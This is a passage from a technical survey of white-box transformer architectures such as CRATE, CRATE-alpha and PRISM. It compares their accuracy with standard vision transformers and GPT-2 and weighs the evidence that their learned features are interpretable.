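Dongchen Huang (2026), in *PRISM*, gives the coding rate a different role. PRISM divides its heads into signal heads, with subspaces $U_s$, and noise heads, with subspaces $U_n$. It aims to make the tokens' coding rate high in the signal subspaces and low in the noise subspaces:

$$\max_Z\; R(U_s^\top Z) - \lambda R(U_n^\top Z).$$

Each layer adds the softmax attention of the signal heads and subtracts $\lambda$ times that of the noise heads. The computation grows quadratically with the number of tokens. The two kinds of head also encode word positions at different frequencies, which encourages signal heads to attend to words far back in a text and noise heads to attend to nearby ones. Huang chose the frequencies by analogy with resonance in physics rather than deriving them from the coding rate.

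A 124-million-parameter PRISM model trained on about 18 billion tokens of OpenWebText reached a loss of about 3.10, compared with 2.85 for GPT-2. The PRISM model used settings from a smaller experiment without further tuning.

### One objective, several layers

The designs differ in how closely their layers follow a gradient. The table describes the layers as derived, before training changes any output matrix.

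| Design | Cost in tokens | Main approximation | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Quadratic | Truncated series, then softmax | Added |
| ToST | Linear | Upper bound on the rate | Subtracted |
| SToST | Linear | Tighter upper bound | Subtracted |
| AoT | Quadratic | Softmax as a denoiser | Added |
| AoT-ADMM | Quadratic | Truncated series, then softmax | Added, with the token scaled down |
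| CBSA | Linear | Representatives, then softmax | Sign learned |
| PRISM | Quadratic | Softmax in place of the gradient | Added for signal, subtracted for noise |

ToST and SToST address the sign objection most directly, because their update is a true gradient step on a stated bound when the memberships are fixed. To achieve this, they ignore some or all of the correlations between coordinates.

CRATE and PRISM both add softmax attention, but CRATE's derivation treats this as lowering the coding rate within its subspaces, while PRISM's treats it as raising the rate within its signal subspaces. Before normalization, the evidence favours PRISM's interpretation, since Hu and colleagues found that adding the attention output raised $R^c$ at every layer of their untrained stack. If the same formula can be presented as either raising or lowering the rate, its resemblance to attention is weak evidence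 for the derivation that produced it.

Wen and colleagues view the variety more favourably, showing that their formula yields several known kinds of attention, depending on the representatives. If every token represents itself, the softmax version becomes MSSA. If the representatives lie along the principal directions of the tokens, the exact version resembles linear attention, which avoids the large matrix of token pairs by multiplying in a different order. If those directions are also the same for every image, the result is essentially ToST's attention. As a result, MSSA can move each token separately, linear attention can only adapt its directions to the image, and ToST can only rescale fixed axes. The accuracies of MSSA and TSSA in the controlled comparison fit this account.

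MSSA has the highest accuracy even though its connection to the gradient is the loosest, and ToST's attention, which follows the gradient most closely, has the lowest accuracy. This does not fit the idea that a more faithful derivation gives a better network. Flexibility seems to matter more than fidelity here, although the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The objective therefore narrows the choice of layer, but the designer still decides whether tokens have group memberships, which bound or algorithm to use, and which terms to leave to the training loss. Good accuracy is evidence for the objective and these decisions together, so experiments like removing CBSA's contraction step are needed to isolate the objective's contribution.

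ToST is the best evidence that derivation can produce new designs, because its derived attention layer looks quite unlike the standard one and still works. However, Wen and colleagues classify the layer as channel attention, a technique from convolutional networks that rescales each feature according to the whole input. Those networks typically predict the scaling factors with a small MLP, while ToST computes them with an explicit formula.

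## ImageNet accuracy compared with standard vision transformers

Accuracy has to be measured separately because a derived layer can follow its objective closely and still classify badly. On ImageNet-1K, the published gaps between CRATE or CRATE-alpha and a standard ViT range from 0.6 to 13.2 percentage points. The range is wide largely because the models differ in size, training data, training recipe and image resolution.

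The table below lists the main results. Hugo Touvron and colleagues published DeiT and DeiT III, two training recipes for ViTs, in 2021 and 2022. Both rely on heavy data augmentation, such as blending two training images into one, and leave the architecture almost unchanged. Rows marked "2020" are the ViTs of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and rows marked "same recipe" are ViTs that CRATE's designers trained.

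One operation is a multiplication and the addition that follows it. Counts marked ≈ are estimates from the matrix sizes. Parameter counts are for models with a 1,000-output classifier, and patches are 16 pixels wide unless the model's name includes a different size.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Pre-training | Resolution | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | ≈1.8 | None | 224 | 66.7% |
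| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | ≈3.8 | None | 224 | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | ≈6.4 | None | 224 | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | ≈22 | None | 224 | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny, same recipe | 5.7 | ≈1.3 | None | 224 | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small, same recipe | 22.1 | ≈4.6 | None | 224 | 72.4% |
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT | 5.7 | ≈1.3 | None | 224 | 72.2% |
| ViT-Small, DeiT | 22.1 | ≈4.6 | None | 224 | 79.8% |
| ViT-Base, DeiT | 86.6 | 17.6 | None | 224 | 81.8% |
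| CRATE-B/8 | 22.8 | ≈34 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 79.5% |
| ViT-S/8, same recipe | 22 | ≈22 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/8, same recipe | 86.5 | ≈78 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 85.8% |
| CRATE-alpha-B/16 | 72.3 | 25.8 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 81.2% |
| CRATE-alpha-B/8 | 72 | ≈111 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 83.2% |
| CRATE-alpha-L/14 | 253.7 | 119.7 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 83.9% |
| CRATE-alpha-L/8 | 254 | ≈386 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 85.1% |
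| CRATE-alpha-L/16 | 254 | 210 | ImageNet-21K | 336 | 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16, 2020 | 86.5 | ≈55 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 84.0% |
| ViT-L/16, 2020 | 304 | 191 | ImageNet-21K | 384 | 85.2% |
| ViT-Small, DeiT III | 22 | ≈4.6 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 83.1% |
| ViT-Base, DeiT III | 86.6 | 17.6 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 85.7% |
| ViT-Large, DeiT III | 304 | ≈62 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 87.0% |

### Training on ImageNet-1K alone

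Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's performance as "very close" to that of ViT. They base this on comparisons between networks with similar numbers of parameters, mainly CRATE-Base and ViT-Small. CRATE-Base is 1.6 percentage points less accurate than ViT-Small on ImageNet-1K and 1.9 points less accurate on ImageNet ReaL, a relabelled version of the validation set.

At these sizes and with this training, the two networks also perform similarly after fine-tuning on smaller datasets. CRATE-Base's accuracy is 0.4 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.5 lower on CIFAR-100, 0.2 higher on a dataset of flowers, and 3.3 lower on a dataset of cats and dogs.

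CRATE-Large has almost fourteen times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny but is slightly less accurate on ImageNet, with 71.3% against 71.5%.

The ViTs in this comparison are also weak for their size. Both architectures were trained for 150 epochs with only random cropping and flipping as augmentation. ViT-Small has nearly four times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny but scores only 0.9 points higher, which suggests that this training limits its accuracy. With the DeiT training recipe, ViT-Small's accuracy rises from 72.4% to 79.8%, and its lead over CRATE-Base grows from 1.6 points to 9.0. With DeiT III, it reaches 81.4% when trained on ImageNet-1K alone, a lead of 10.6 points.

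The DeiT training recipe makes much less difference for the smallest networks. It raises ViT-Tiny's accuracy by 0.7 points, so ViT-Tiny's lead over CRATE-Tiny grows only from 4.8 points to 5.5.

CRATE might also gain from a better training recipe. Its accuracy rises by only half a point from Base to Large, much as the ViTs' accuracy barely rose from Tiny to Small. Longer training alone does not help, as doubling the 150 epochs raised CRATE-Base only from 70.8% to 70.9%, but stronger augmentation might. No one appears to have published results for the original CRATE with either DeiT recipe. The 1.6-point gap therefore comes from a fair comparison under poor training conditions, while the 9-point gap compares a well-trained ViT with a CRATE that might be more accurate if trained better.

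The training recipe also affects whether larger ViTs are more accurate. Yu and colleagues point out that CRATE improves with every increase in size, whereas ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K do not always. Among the 2020 ViTs, the Large model scored 76.5%, below the Base model's 77.9%. But when ViTs are trained on ImageNet-1K alone with the DeiT III recipe, accuracy rises from 81.4% for Small to 83.8% for Base and 84.9% for Large. The gain from Base to Large is about twice CRATE's half a point.

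CRATE's designers also compared the architectures after training without labels, using DINO. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet-1K for CRATE-B/8 and 75.6% for ViT-S/8. The 8.2-point gap is much wider than after supervised training, although the two networks again have about the same number of parameters. The designers made few changes to DINO's settings for CRATE and trained it for 100 epochs instead of the usual 400 to 800, so some of the gap may come from incomplete training.

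### The 13-point contrast

To motivate CRATE-alpha, Yang and colleagues cite a "significant performance gap" between CRATE-B/16, at 70.8%, and ViT-B/16, at 84.0%. However, they state on their project page that CRATE was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the ViT was pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K.

The 84.0% figure matches the result that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published for ViT-B/16 after this pre-training. The same network scored 77.9% when they trained it on ImageNet-1K alone, so the extra data accounts for about 6 of the 13 points. They also fine-tuned at 384 pixels, which gives 576 patches per image, while CRATE-B/16 used 224-pixel images, which give 196. ViT-Base has nearly four times as many parameters as CRATE-Base.

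*Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* gives a better comparison, using CRATE and ViT models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K for the same number of epochs with the same optimizer. With 8-pixel patches, CRATE-Base reached 79.5% accuracy and ViT-Base, which has the same depth and width, reached 85.8%. This 6.3-point gap is less than half the earlier gap of 13.2 points.

The gap shrinks to 1.4 points if we match parameter counts instead: ViT-S/8, pre-trained on the same data, scored 80.9%, compared with 79.5% for CRATE-B/8. The gap on ImageNet-1K was 1.6 points, so the difference at equal parameters stays about the same with more data, at least under the group's own training recipes.

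CRATE-alpha-B/8 reached 83.2% accuracy, 3.7 points above CRATE-B/8. Both networks use 8-pixel patches and ImageNet-21K, but CRATE-alpha has three times as many parameters and a different training recipe. Its gain closes somewhat more than half of the gap between CRATE-B/8 and the group's ViT-B/8.

### Whether CRATE-alpha scales better

Yang and colleagues argue that CRATE-alpha scales much better than CRATE. Going from Base to Large raises CRATE's accuracy by 0.5 points, while CRATE-alpha gains 3.7 points with 32-pixel patches and 1.9 with 8-pixel patches.

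This comparison also confounds architecture with training data, because the CRATE models were trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the CRATE-alpha models used ImageNet-21K as well. Large networks often need more data to outperform smaller ones. Among the 2020 ViTs, for example, the Large model was less accurate than the Base model when trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but more accurate after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. The published comparison does not include a CRATE-Large pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the new sparse-coding block.

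The evidence for the new block is stronger. In the ablation described earlier, Yang and colleagues trained CRATE-B/32 and its modified versions on the same data with the same recipe, and accuracy rose from 68.5% to 76.5%. This supports the claim that CRATE-alpha is better than CRATE at Base size, but it does not show how the advantage changes with size.

### The claim of over 80% with a quarter of the parameters

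Yu and colleagues state on the CRATE project page that CRATE exceeds 80% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with a quarter as many parameters as ViT. They cite no source for this there, and no published result matches it exactly.

The closest is CRATE-B/8 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which scored 79.5%. Its published parameter count for this experiment is 38.8 million, 38% of ViT-B/8's 102.6 million. Both counts include the pre-training classifier, which has 21,841 outputs and almost 17 million parameters in either network. With an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier, the counts are about 22.8 million and 86.5 million, and the ratio falls to 26%.

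The claim therefore probably refers to this model, with the accuracy rounded up. It omits that the ViT with four times as many parameters scored 85.8%. CRATE-alpha exceeds 80%, but its Base model has 84% as many parameters as ViT-Base.

### Equal parameters, equal shape and equal compute

Two networks can be the same size in several senses, and for CRATE the choice changes the result. The ImageNet-1K models from the group's own runs illustrate this, with ViT-Small as the fixed point of comparison:

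- CRATE-Base has about the same number of parameters as ViT-Small and trails it by 1.6 points.
- CRATE-Small is the nearest in computation, with about 3.8 billion operations per image against 4.6 billion, and trails by 3.2 points.
- CRATE-Tiny has the same shape, with twelve layers and tokens of length 384, and trails by 5.7 points.

Comparing models with similar numbers of parameters favours CRATE because it uses some of its matrices more than once. The attention block multiplies by $U_k$ once and uses the result as query, key and value, but the ISTA block multiplies by its dictionary at least twice, once to rebuild the token and once to correct it. CRATE-Base also has wider tokens than ViT-Small, so comparisons between tokens take more computation. It needs about 40% more operations than ViT-Small for a similar number of parameters, or about 50% more with 8-pixel patches.

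CRATE-alpha-B/16 has 16% fewer parameters than ViT-B/16 but needs 47% more operations, because its second sparse-coding step reuses the large dictionary. On the same graphics card, it processes 233 images per second, while ViT-B/16 processes 375. CRATE-alpha-L/14 is also slower than ViT-L/14, at 56 images per second compared with 85. Yang and colleagues describe CRATE-alpha's computational requirements as "slightly higher" than ViT's, which understates the difference.

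Yang and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training by pre-training a Large CRATE-alpha model with 32-pixel patches and switching to 8-pixel patches only for fine-tuning. The model reached 84.2% after 6,138 TPU core-hours in total, compared with 83.9% after 9,819 core-hours for the L/14 model and 85.1% after 38,997 core-hours for a model that used 8-pixel patches throughout. A ViT could use the same method, so the method reduces the compute CRATE-alpha needs without improving its position against ViT.

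### The matched test at Large size

In one test by Yang and colleagues with nearly equal computation, CRATE-alpha-L/16 reached 84.6% accuracy at a resolution of 336 pixels, compared with 85.2% for ViT-L/16. CRATE-alpha-L/16 needed 210 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 needed 191 billion, but they ran at almost the same speed (35.53 and 35.56 images per second).

The two networks processed images of different sizes. At 336 pixels, ViT-L/16 would need only about 143 billion operations. The figure of 191 billion fits a resolution of 384, the resolution at which Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained 85.2%. CRATE-alpha matched the ViT's computation by taking a smaller image. Matching computation is a reasonable way to compare networks, and a gap of 0.6 points is small.

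Yang and colleagues infer from this result and the Base models that the gap to ViT narrows as the networks grow. At Base size, CRATE-alpha reaches 81.2% and ViT reaches 84.0%, a gap of 2.8 points. But CRATE-alpha-B/16 used 224-pixel images, while ViT used 384-pixel images and about twice as many operations. In the Large test, ViT used slightly fewer operations than CRATE-alpha, so some of the apparent narrowing comes from the change in resolution. The gap may still narrow somewhat with size, because CRATE-alpha-L/14 trails ViT-L/16 by 1.3 points with 224-pixel images and fewer operations.

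The ViT in this test also dates from 2020. With the DeiT III recipe and ImageNet-21K pre-training, ViT-Large reaches 87.0% at 224 pixels, 2.4 points above CRATE-alpha-L/16, with less than a third of the operations. ViT-Small reaches 83.1% with this recipe, ahead of CRATE-alpha-B/16, which has more than three times as many parameters.

Yang and colleagues drew on both DeiT recipes for their own, so the objection about weak training applies less to CRATE-alpha than to the original CRATE. The recipes still differ in many details, and nobody appears to have trained both architectures with the full DeiT III recipe. On the available evidence, CRATE-alpha trails a 2020 ViT-Large by about half a point at equal computation, and a well-trained ViT-Large by two to three points.

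### Replacing one block at a time

In the ablation described earlier, replacing the ISTA block with an MLP raised CRATE's accuracy. The ablation covered all four combinations of derived and standard blocks, so the results also show the effect of the attention block.

These networks are called Small, after ViT-Small. The published parameter count implies tokens of length 384, so the pure CRATE version has the same width as CRATE-Tiny in the first table. The parameter counts below are estimates for the large matrices in all twelve layers.

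| Attention | Second block | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE's MSSA | ISTA | 5.3 | 74.2% |
| Standard | ISTA | 8.8 | 77.8% |
| CRATE's MSSA | MLP | 17.7 | 79.2% |
| Standard | MLP | 21.2 | 80.9% |

Replacing the ISTA block with an MLP improves accuracy more than replacing CRATE's attention with standard attention. The MLP adds 5.0 points with CRATE's attention and 3.1 with standard attention, while standard attention adds 3.6 points with ISTA and 1.7 with an MLP. Each replacement helps less when the other is already in place, so the two standard blocks partly make up for the same weakness.

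Both changes also add parameters, about 3.5 million for standard attention and about 12.4 million for the MLP. Per added parameter, standard attention improves accuracy more than twice as much as the MLP. This fits the restriction noted earlier, that a head with one shared matrix can only attend strongly to tokens with similar coordinates. That restriction would also explain why CRATE-alpha, which leaves the attention unchanged, still trails ViT even though its second block is as large as an MLP.

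The ablation does not separate the effect of a block's form from that of its size, but a comparison with the wider CRATE-B/8 helps to do so. Its layers have about as many parameters as those of the full ViT in the table, and it scores 79.5%. Widening CRATE therefore recovers 5.3 of the 6.7 points lost by using the derived blocks, but requires about 50% more operations. Most of the loss at equal shape seems to come from the smaller number of parameters, and the rest from the form of the layers or the way the group trained them.

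### Zero-shot classification with the Huge model

Yang and colleagues trained their largest models on pairs of images and captions from the DataComp-1B dataset. In this training, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption. The image encoder can then be used for zero-shot classification, which requires no training on ImageNet labels. The vector of a new image is compared with the text vectors of the 1,000 class names, and the closest is chosen.

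Yang and colleagues used CRATE-alpha as the image encoder. Their text encoder was a large pretrained transformer from an earlier project, CLIPA, which they kept fixed. To save computation, they first trained on 2.56 billion samples with images of 84 × 84 pixels, then on 512 million samples at the usual 224 × 224.

CRATE-alpha's accuracy on ImageNet-1K continued to improve with size, reaching 72.3% with the Huge model, which has 527 million parameters. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points from the Base model to the Large model and by 2.5 points from Large to Huge. Part of the first gain came from a change in patch size, since the Base model used 16-pixel patches and the two larger models used 14-pixel patches.

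Yang and colleagues also trained a ViT-H/14 "to explore the performance ceiling" and found it more accurate, though they plot its accuracy without stating the number. They trained the ViT with batches twice as large, shorter captions and extra colour augmentation, and it averaged all the patch tokens instead of using a class token. The result shows that a standard ViT can do better in this setting, but because of these differences it is not a controlled measurement of how much better.

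The text encoder in this experiment is an ordinary transformer, so the white-box derivation covers only the image encoder. Zero-shot accuracy depends on the text encoder's representations of the class names, which CRATE-alpha's image encoder learned to match.

### Language models

The gap to standard transformers is wider for text, where the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next word or word fragment. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

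All the models below were evaluated on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Yang and colleagues report all the results in the table except that of the smaller GPT-2, which CRATE's designers trained to match CRATE in size.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 | 2.85 | 17 |
| GPT-2, smaller version | 64 | 3.04 | 21 |
| CRATE-alpha-Base | 120 | 3.14 | 23 |
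| CRATE-alpha-Small | 57 | 3.28 | 27 |
| CRATE | 60 | 3.37 | 29 |

At about 60 million parameters, CRATE trails GPT-2 by 0.33, and CRATE-alpha trails it by 0.24. CRATE-alpha with 120 million parameters also trails the GPT-2 model with about 60 million.

Yang and colleagues ran out of time and computing resources before CRATE-alpha finished training. The Small model had completed 80% of its planned steps and the Base model 55%, so both losses would probably have fallen further. The original CRATE completed all 600,000 steps, so unfinished training cannot explain its gap.

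CRATE also scored below standard transformers on tests of understanding text. A 61-million-parameter CRATE was trained to fill in missing words, as in the language model BERT, and then fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its average score was 74.4, compared with 77.5 for a 41-million-parameter BERT and 82.0 for a 110-million-parameter one. CRATE came close to a ViT with the same number of parameters on ImageNet, but on GLUE it scored below a BERT with a third fewer.

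The comparison used BERT models released by Google, so the training was not identical. Still, the later white-box designs were also further behind on text than on images. This may be because language relies more on relations between unlike tokens, such as a verb and its subject, which a head with shared matrices handles poorly. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

### Standard ViTs at larger scale

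The largest standard ViTs are much bigger than the models in these comparisons. A two-billion-parameter ViT from Google reached 90.45% on ImageNet-1K in 2021, after pre-training on a private dataset of about three billion images. Google later trained a ViT with 22 billion parameters. In August 2025, Meta released DINOv3, whose largest ViT has seven billion parameters and was trained without labels on 1.7 billion images. A linear classifier on its frozen features reaches 88.4%.

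CRATE-alpha-L/8, from 2024, has the highest ImageNet-1K accuracy of the white-box models covered here, at 85.1%. The largest of these models, CRATE-alpha-Huge, has about a quarter as many parameters as Google's 2021 network and less than a tenth as many as DINOv3. There appears to be no white-box vision model with a billion parameters or more, so nobody knows whether the accuracy gap with standard vision transformers would close, persist or grow at that scale.

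CRATE's designers acknowledge that a gap to standard transformers remains and leave closing it to future work. The designs from 2025 and 2026 mostly aim instead for more efficient attention or fewer parameters, and several of them report results only on CIFAR.

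## Whether people can read the learned features

Yu and colleagues wanted to show that a network can perform well and still be interpretable, not to beat standard transformers on accuracy. For images, most of the evidence that people can read CRATE's features concerns object outlines. A separate study looks at single neurons in language models.

### Object outlines in attention maps

In every attention head, the class token assigns a weight to each patch of the image. Arranged in the patches' original positions, these weights form a map of where the head attends. For patch $i$ and head $k$ of a CRATE layer, the weight is

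$$a_i = \frac{\exp\langle U_k^\top z_i,\, U_k^\top z_{\text{class}}\rangle}{\sum_j \exp\langle U_k^\top z_j,\, U_k^\top z_{\text{class}}\rangle}.$$

The map is bright where a patch's coordinates in the subspace resemble those of the class token. For a ViT, the formula uses the class token's query and the patches' keys instead.

In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, CRATE's designers compared these maps in CRATE and ViT models they had pre-trained on ImageNet-21K labels. Many of CRATE's maps outline the main object in the image, unlike most of the ViT's, although the training data contained no outlines. Researchers had already seen such outlines in ViTs trained with DINO, which uses no labels, but not in the late layers of ViTs trained to classify.

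CRATE's designers scored the maps on 1,449 images from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset, in which people had marked the objects. They selected the 60% of patches with the highest weights and compared this area with the marked object. The score is the number of patches in both areas divided by the number in at least one. For each kind of object in an image, they used the head with the best score.

| Model | Training | Overlap with marked objects |
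|---|---|---|
| CRATE-S/8 | Labels | 23.9% |
| CRATE-B/8 | Labels | 23.6% |
| ViT-S/8 | Labels | 14.1% |
| ViT-B/8 | Labels | 19.2% |
| ViT-S/8 | DINO, no labels | 27.0% |
| ViT-B/8 | DINO, no labels | 27.3% |

CRATE beats the ViTs trained with labels at both sizes, but its lead shrinks from 9.8 points for the Small models to 4.4 for the Base models because only the ViTs improve with size.

The scoring rule makes these numbers hard to interpret because it always selects 60% of the image. If an object covers 20 of 100 patches, even a perfect map scores only 20/60, or 33%, because the rule also selects 40 patches outside the object. A random choice of 60 patches would include about 12 of the object's 20 and score about 18%. For objects of this size, a perfect map would beat a random one by only about 15 points, and ViT-S/8's score would be below chance. The paper doesn't report scores for random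 maps or untrained networks.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, includes that baseline and uses a more flexible rule. This rule keeps the patches that together hold 60% of the attention, so a map concentrated on a small object gives a small area. On the same dataset, ViT-S/8 scored 21.8% with random weights, 23.7% after training with labels and 44.7% after DINO training. DINO's advantage over training with labels was 21 points under this rule, compared with 13 under the rule that always selects 60% of the patches. CRATE trails DINO by about three or four points in the table, but the table uses the less flexible rule, so the real difference may be larger.

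How well attention maps match objects also depends on the layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured this overlap in ordinary ViT-B/16 models, using the best head in every layer. In all the models, the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6. In the ViT trained with labels, it then dropped around the middle of the network, and the later maps turned into repeating patterns with no obvious spatial meaning. The paper suggests that the later layers no longer analyse the scene and instead compute the final decision.

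An ordinary classifier can thus separate objects from the background in its earlier layers. CRATE may differ in that the outlines persist into its late layers, where people usually look for them. One set of published pictures compares CRATE's second-to-last layer with the ViT's last layer. Comparing each network's best layer would be fairer.

### Finding separate objects with MaskCut

CRATE's designers also used MaskCut, a method that finds objects from patch features without further training. It computes the similarity of every pair of patches, which for CRATE is the dot product of their subspace coordinates, summed over the heads. It then divides the patches into two groups that are as dissimilar as possible and treats one group as an object. After removing that group, it repeats the division, looking for three objects in total.

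The test used 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with hand-drawn object masks. The table gives average precision (AP) for the masks and for the rectangular boxes around them. AP runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. COCO averages it over several required levels of overlap, from 50% to 95%. Yang and colleagues added the CRATE-alpha results.

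| Model | Training | Mask AP | Box AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/8 | Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/8 | Labels | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CRATE-S/8 | Labels | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| CRATE-B/8 | Labels | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CRATE-alpha-B/8 | Labels | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CRATE-alpha-L/8 | Labels | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| ViT-S/8 | DINO, no labels | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/8 | DINO, no labels | 1.8 | 2.5 |

All these scores are very low. Mask R-CNN, a 2017 network trained on COCO's own masks, scores above 35. The method partly explains the low scores, because COCO images often contain more than three objects and the designers left out MaskCut's usual step for sharpening edges. Still, a network that scores 1.0 finds very few of the objects accurately. The small DINO model, with about 22 million parameters, scores higher than CRATE-alpha-L, which has more than ten times as many.

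CRATE-B's mask AP is 2.5 times ViT-B's, but only 0.6 points higher. Such small differences may not mean much, because the same paper gives CRATE-S/8 a box AP of 1.1 in its main comparison and 0.8 in its ablation, without explaining why. Yang and colleagues say that CRATE-alpha preserves and even improves CRATE's interpretability. The evidence at Base size is a rise in mask AP from 1.0 to 1.1, though the gain from Base to Large is clearer.

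A layer-by-layer test with MaskCut covers layers 7 to 12 of the Base models. CRATE's score improves in deeper layers, and the ViT's stays far below it. This supports the idea that CRATE's late layers separate objects better, but the test leaves out layers 3 to 6, where the attention maps of ordinary ViTs first reach their best overlap.

### Which block causes the effect

To find the cause, CRATE's designers scored Small models with the same four combinations of blocks as in the ImageNet ablation.

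| Attention | Second block | VOC overlap | COCO box AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE's MSSA | ISTA | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| CRATE's MSSA | MLP | 22.0% | 0.2 |
| Standard | ISTA | 18.4% | 0.0 |
| Standard | MLP | 14.1% | 0.0 |

On VOC, using CRATE's attention block in a ViT raises the overlap by 7.9 points, while using its ISTA block raises it by 4.3. On COCO, neither block improves results much without the other.

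The network with CRATE's attention and an MLP is almost a ViT whose query, key and value share one matrix. It keeps most of CRATE's overlap on VOC, and on ImageNet this design was only 1.7 points less accurate than the full ViT. So a network can have readable attention maps without using the whole derived layer or losing as much accuracy as that layer does.

The shared matrix may explain the outlines. A head with a shared matrix favours similar tokens, so its map tends to group similar patches, whereas a standard head's map need not follow any object's shape. If this is right, the outlines would appear whether or not the attention step compresses the tokens. The ablation can't distinguish this explanation from one based on compression.

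Pictures in the paper's appendix show outlines in every tested design with CRATE's attention, including one whose ISTA block allows negative entries. The outlines also depend on training. Pictures of the patch features at successive stages show objects gradually separating from the background, then dividing into parts.

The ablation used only Small models, for which the gap between CRATE and ViT is widest. Replacing ISTA with an MLP cut the Small model's box AP from 0.8 to 0.2. CRATE-alpha's sparse-coding block is close to an MLP, yet CRATE-alpha-B scores slightly higher than CRATE-B. The extra ISTA step in CRATE-alpha might preserve ISTA's benefit, or an MLP might do less harm at Base size. An ablation at Base size would help distinguish these explanations.

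### Heads that seem to find body parts

*Emergence of Segmentation* presents attention heads that seem to attend to the same part of an animal in different images. CRATE's designers passed a picture of a horse through the network and inspected the attention maps of the second-to-last layer. They chose four heads that appeared meaningful, labelled them "leg", "body", "face" and "ear", and then displayed the same heads' maps for other images.

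The labels fit well in the published pictures, but the designers selected the heads by eye and did not measure how often the labels hold. CRATE-B/8, the default model in this part of the paper, has twelve heads in that layer, and the paper doesn't describe what most of the others do. It also doesn't apply the same procedure to a ViT, where a careful search might turn up a few heads that fit a label too.

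Another set of pictures suggests that one-word labels can be too simple. The designers added noise to an image's pixels and looked at the maps of all six heads in one layer of CRATE-S/8. Two seemed to follow edges, and their maps barely changed. A third attended to the texture of a door at first, but moved to the edges as more pixels became noisy.

The paper also visualizes the patch features of several images of the same class by finding the directions in which the features vary most and displaying the first three as red, green and blue. In CRATE, similar parts receive similar colours; for example, the legs of different horses appear red. Judging by these pictures, the colours from the ViT follow the shapes less closely.

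*Teaching Matters* tested numerically whether the features of ordinary ViTs correspond to parts of objects, using the part labels in the PartImageNet dataset. For each labelled part, it averaged the features of the patches inside the outline, clustered the averages, and checked how well the clusters matched the part names. Of six ViTs trained in different ways, the one trained with labels did best.

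That test shows that an ordinary classifier's features can distinguish parts even when its attention maps look meaningless. It supplies the outlines in advance, so it doesn't show that a ViT can locate the parts by itself. CRATE may make information about parts easier to see without containing more of it. No score for CRATE on the same test appears to have been published.

### How a neuron receives a score

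The evidence for language models is more systematic. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2-type models. Yi Ma leads the group that developed CRATE, so this is not an independent test. In the study, a neuron in CRATE is one entry of the sparse code, which corresponds to one pattern in the dictionary, while a neuron in GPT-2 is one entry in the MLP's hidden layer. Bai and Ma gave CRATE a dictionary four times as wide as its tokens, so both designs had the same number of neurons per layer.

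Checking thousands of neurons by hand would take too long, so two other language models check them instead. The explainer, Mistral-7B, is given excerpts of text and the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. The simulator, LLaMA-2-7B, is given only the description and a set of excerpts, and predicts the activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100.

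For example, the explainer described one neuron in a three-layer CRATE as responding to the regulation of mRNA expression, among other biomedical topics. The neuron was active on the word "overexpression" in medical papers and scored 44, far above average.

Bai and Ma used three versions of the test. In the top-and-random version, the simulator receives five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The random-only version uses only the random excerpts. The short-excerpt version, which follows a method from Anthropic, uses eight-token excerpts and a wider range of activation levels. The table gives average scores for CRATE and GPT-2.

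| Layers | Top-and-random: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random-only: CRATE / GPT-2 | Short excerpts: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 on all three tests at every model size except one layer, where GPT-2 scores higher on all three. Bai and Ma report a relative improvement of "up to 103%", which is the random-only result for six layers. With twelve layers, the largest size tested, CRATE is clearly ahead on the random-only test but only slightly ahead on the other two.

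Both designs score low. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so the average description barely helps predict when the neuron is active. Most neurons can remain unexplained even if the score doubles.

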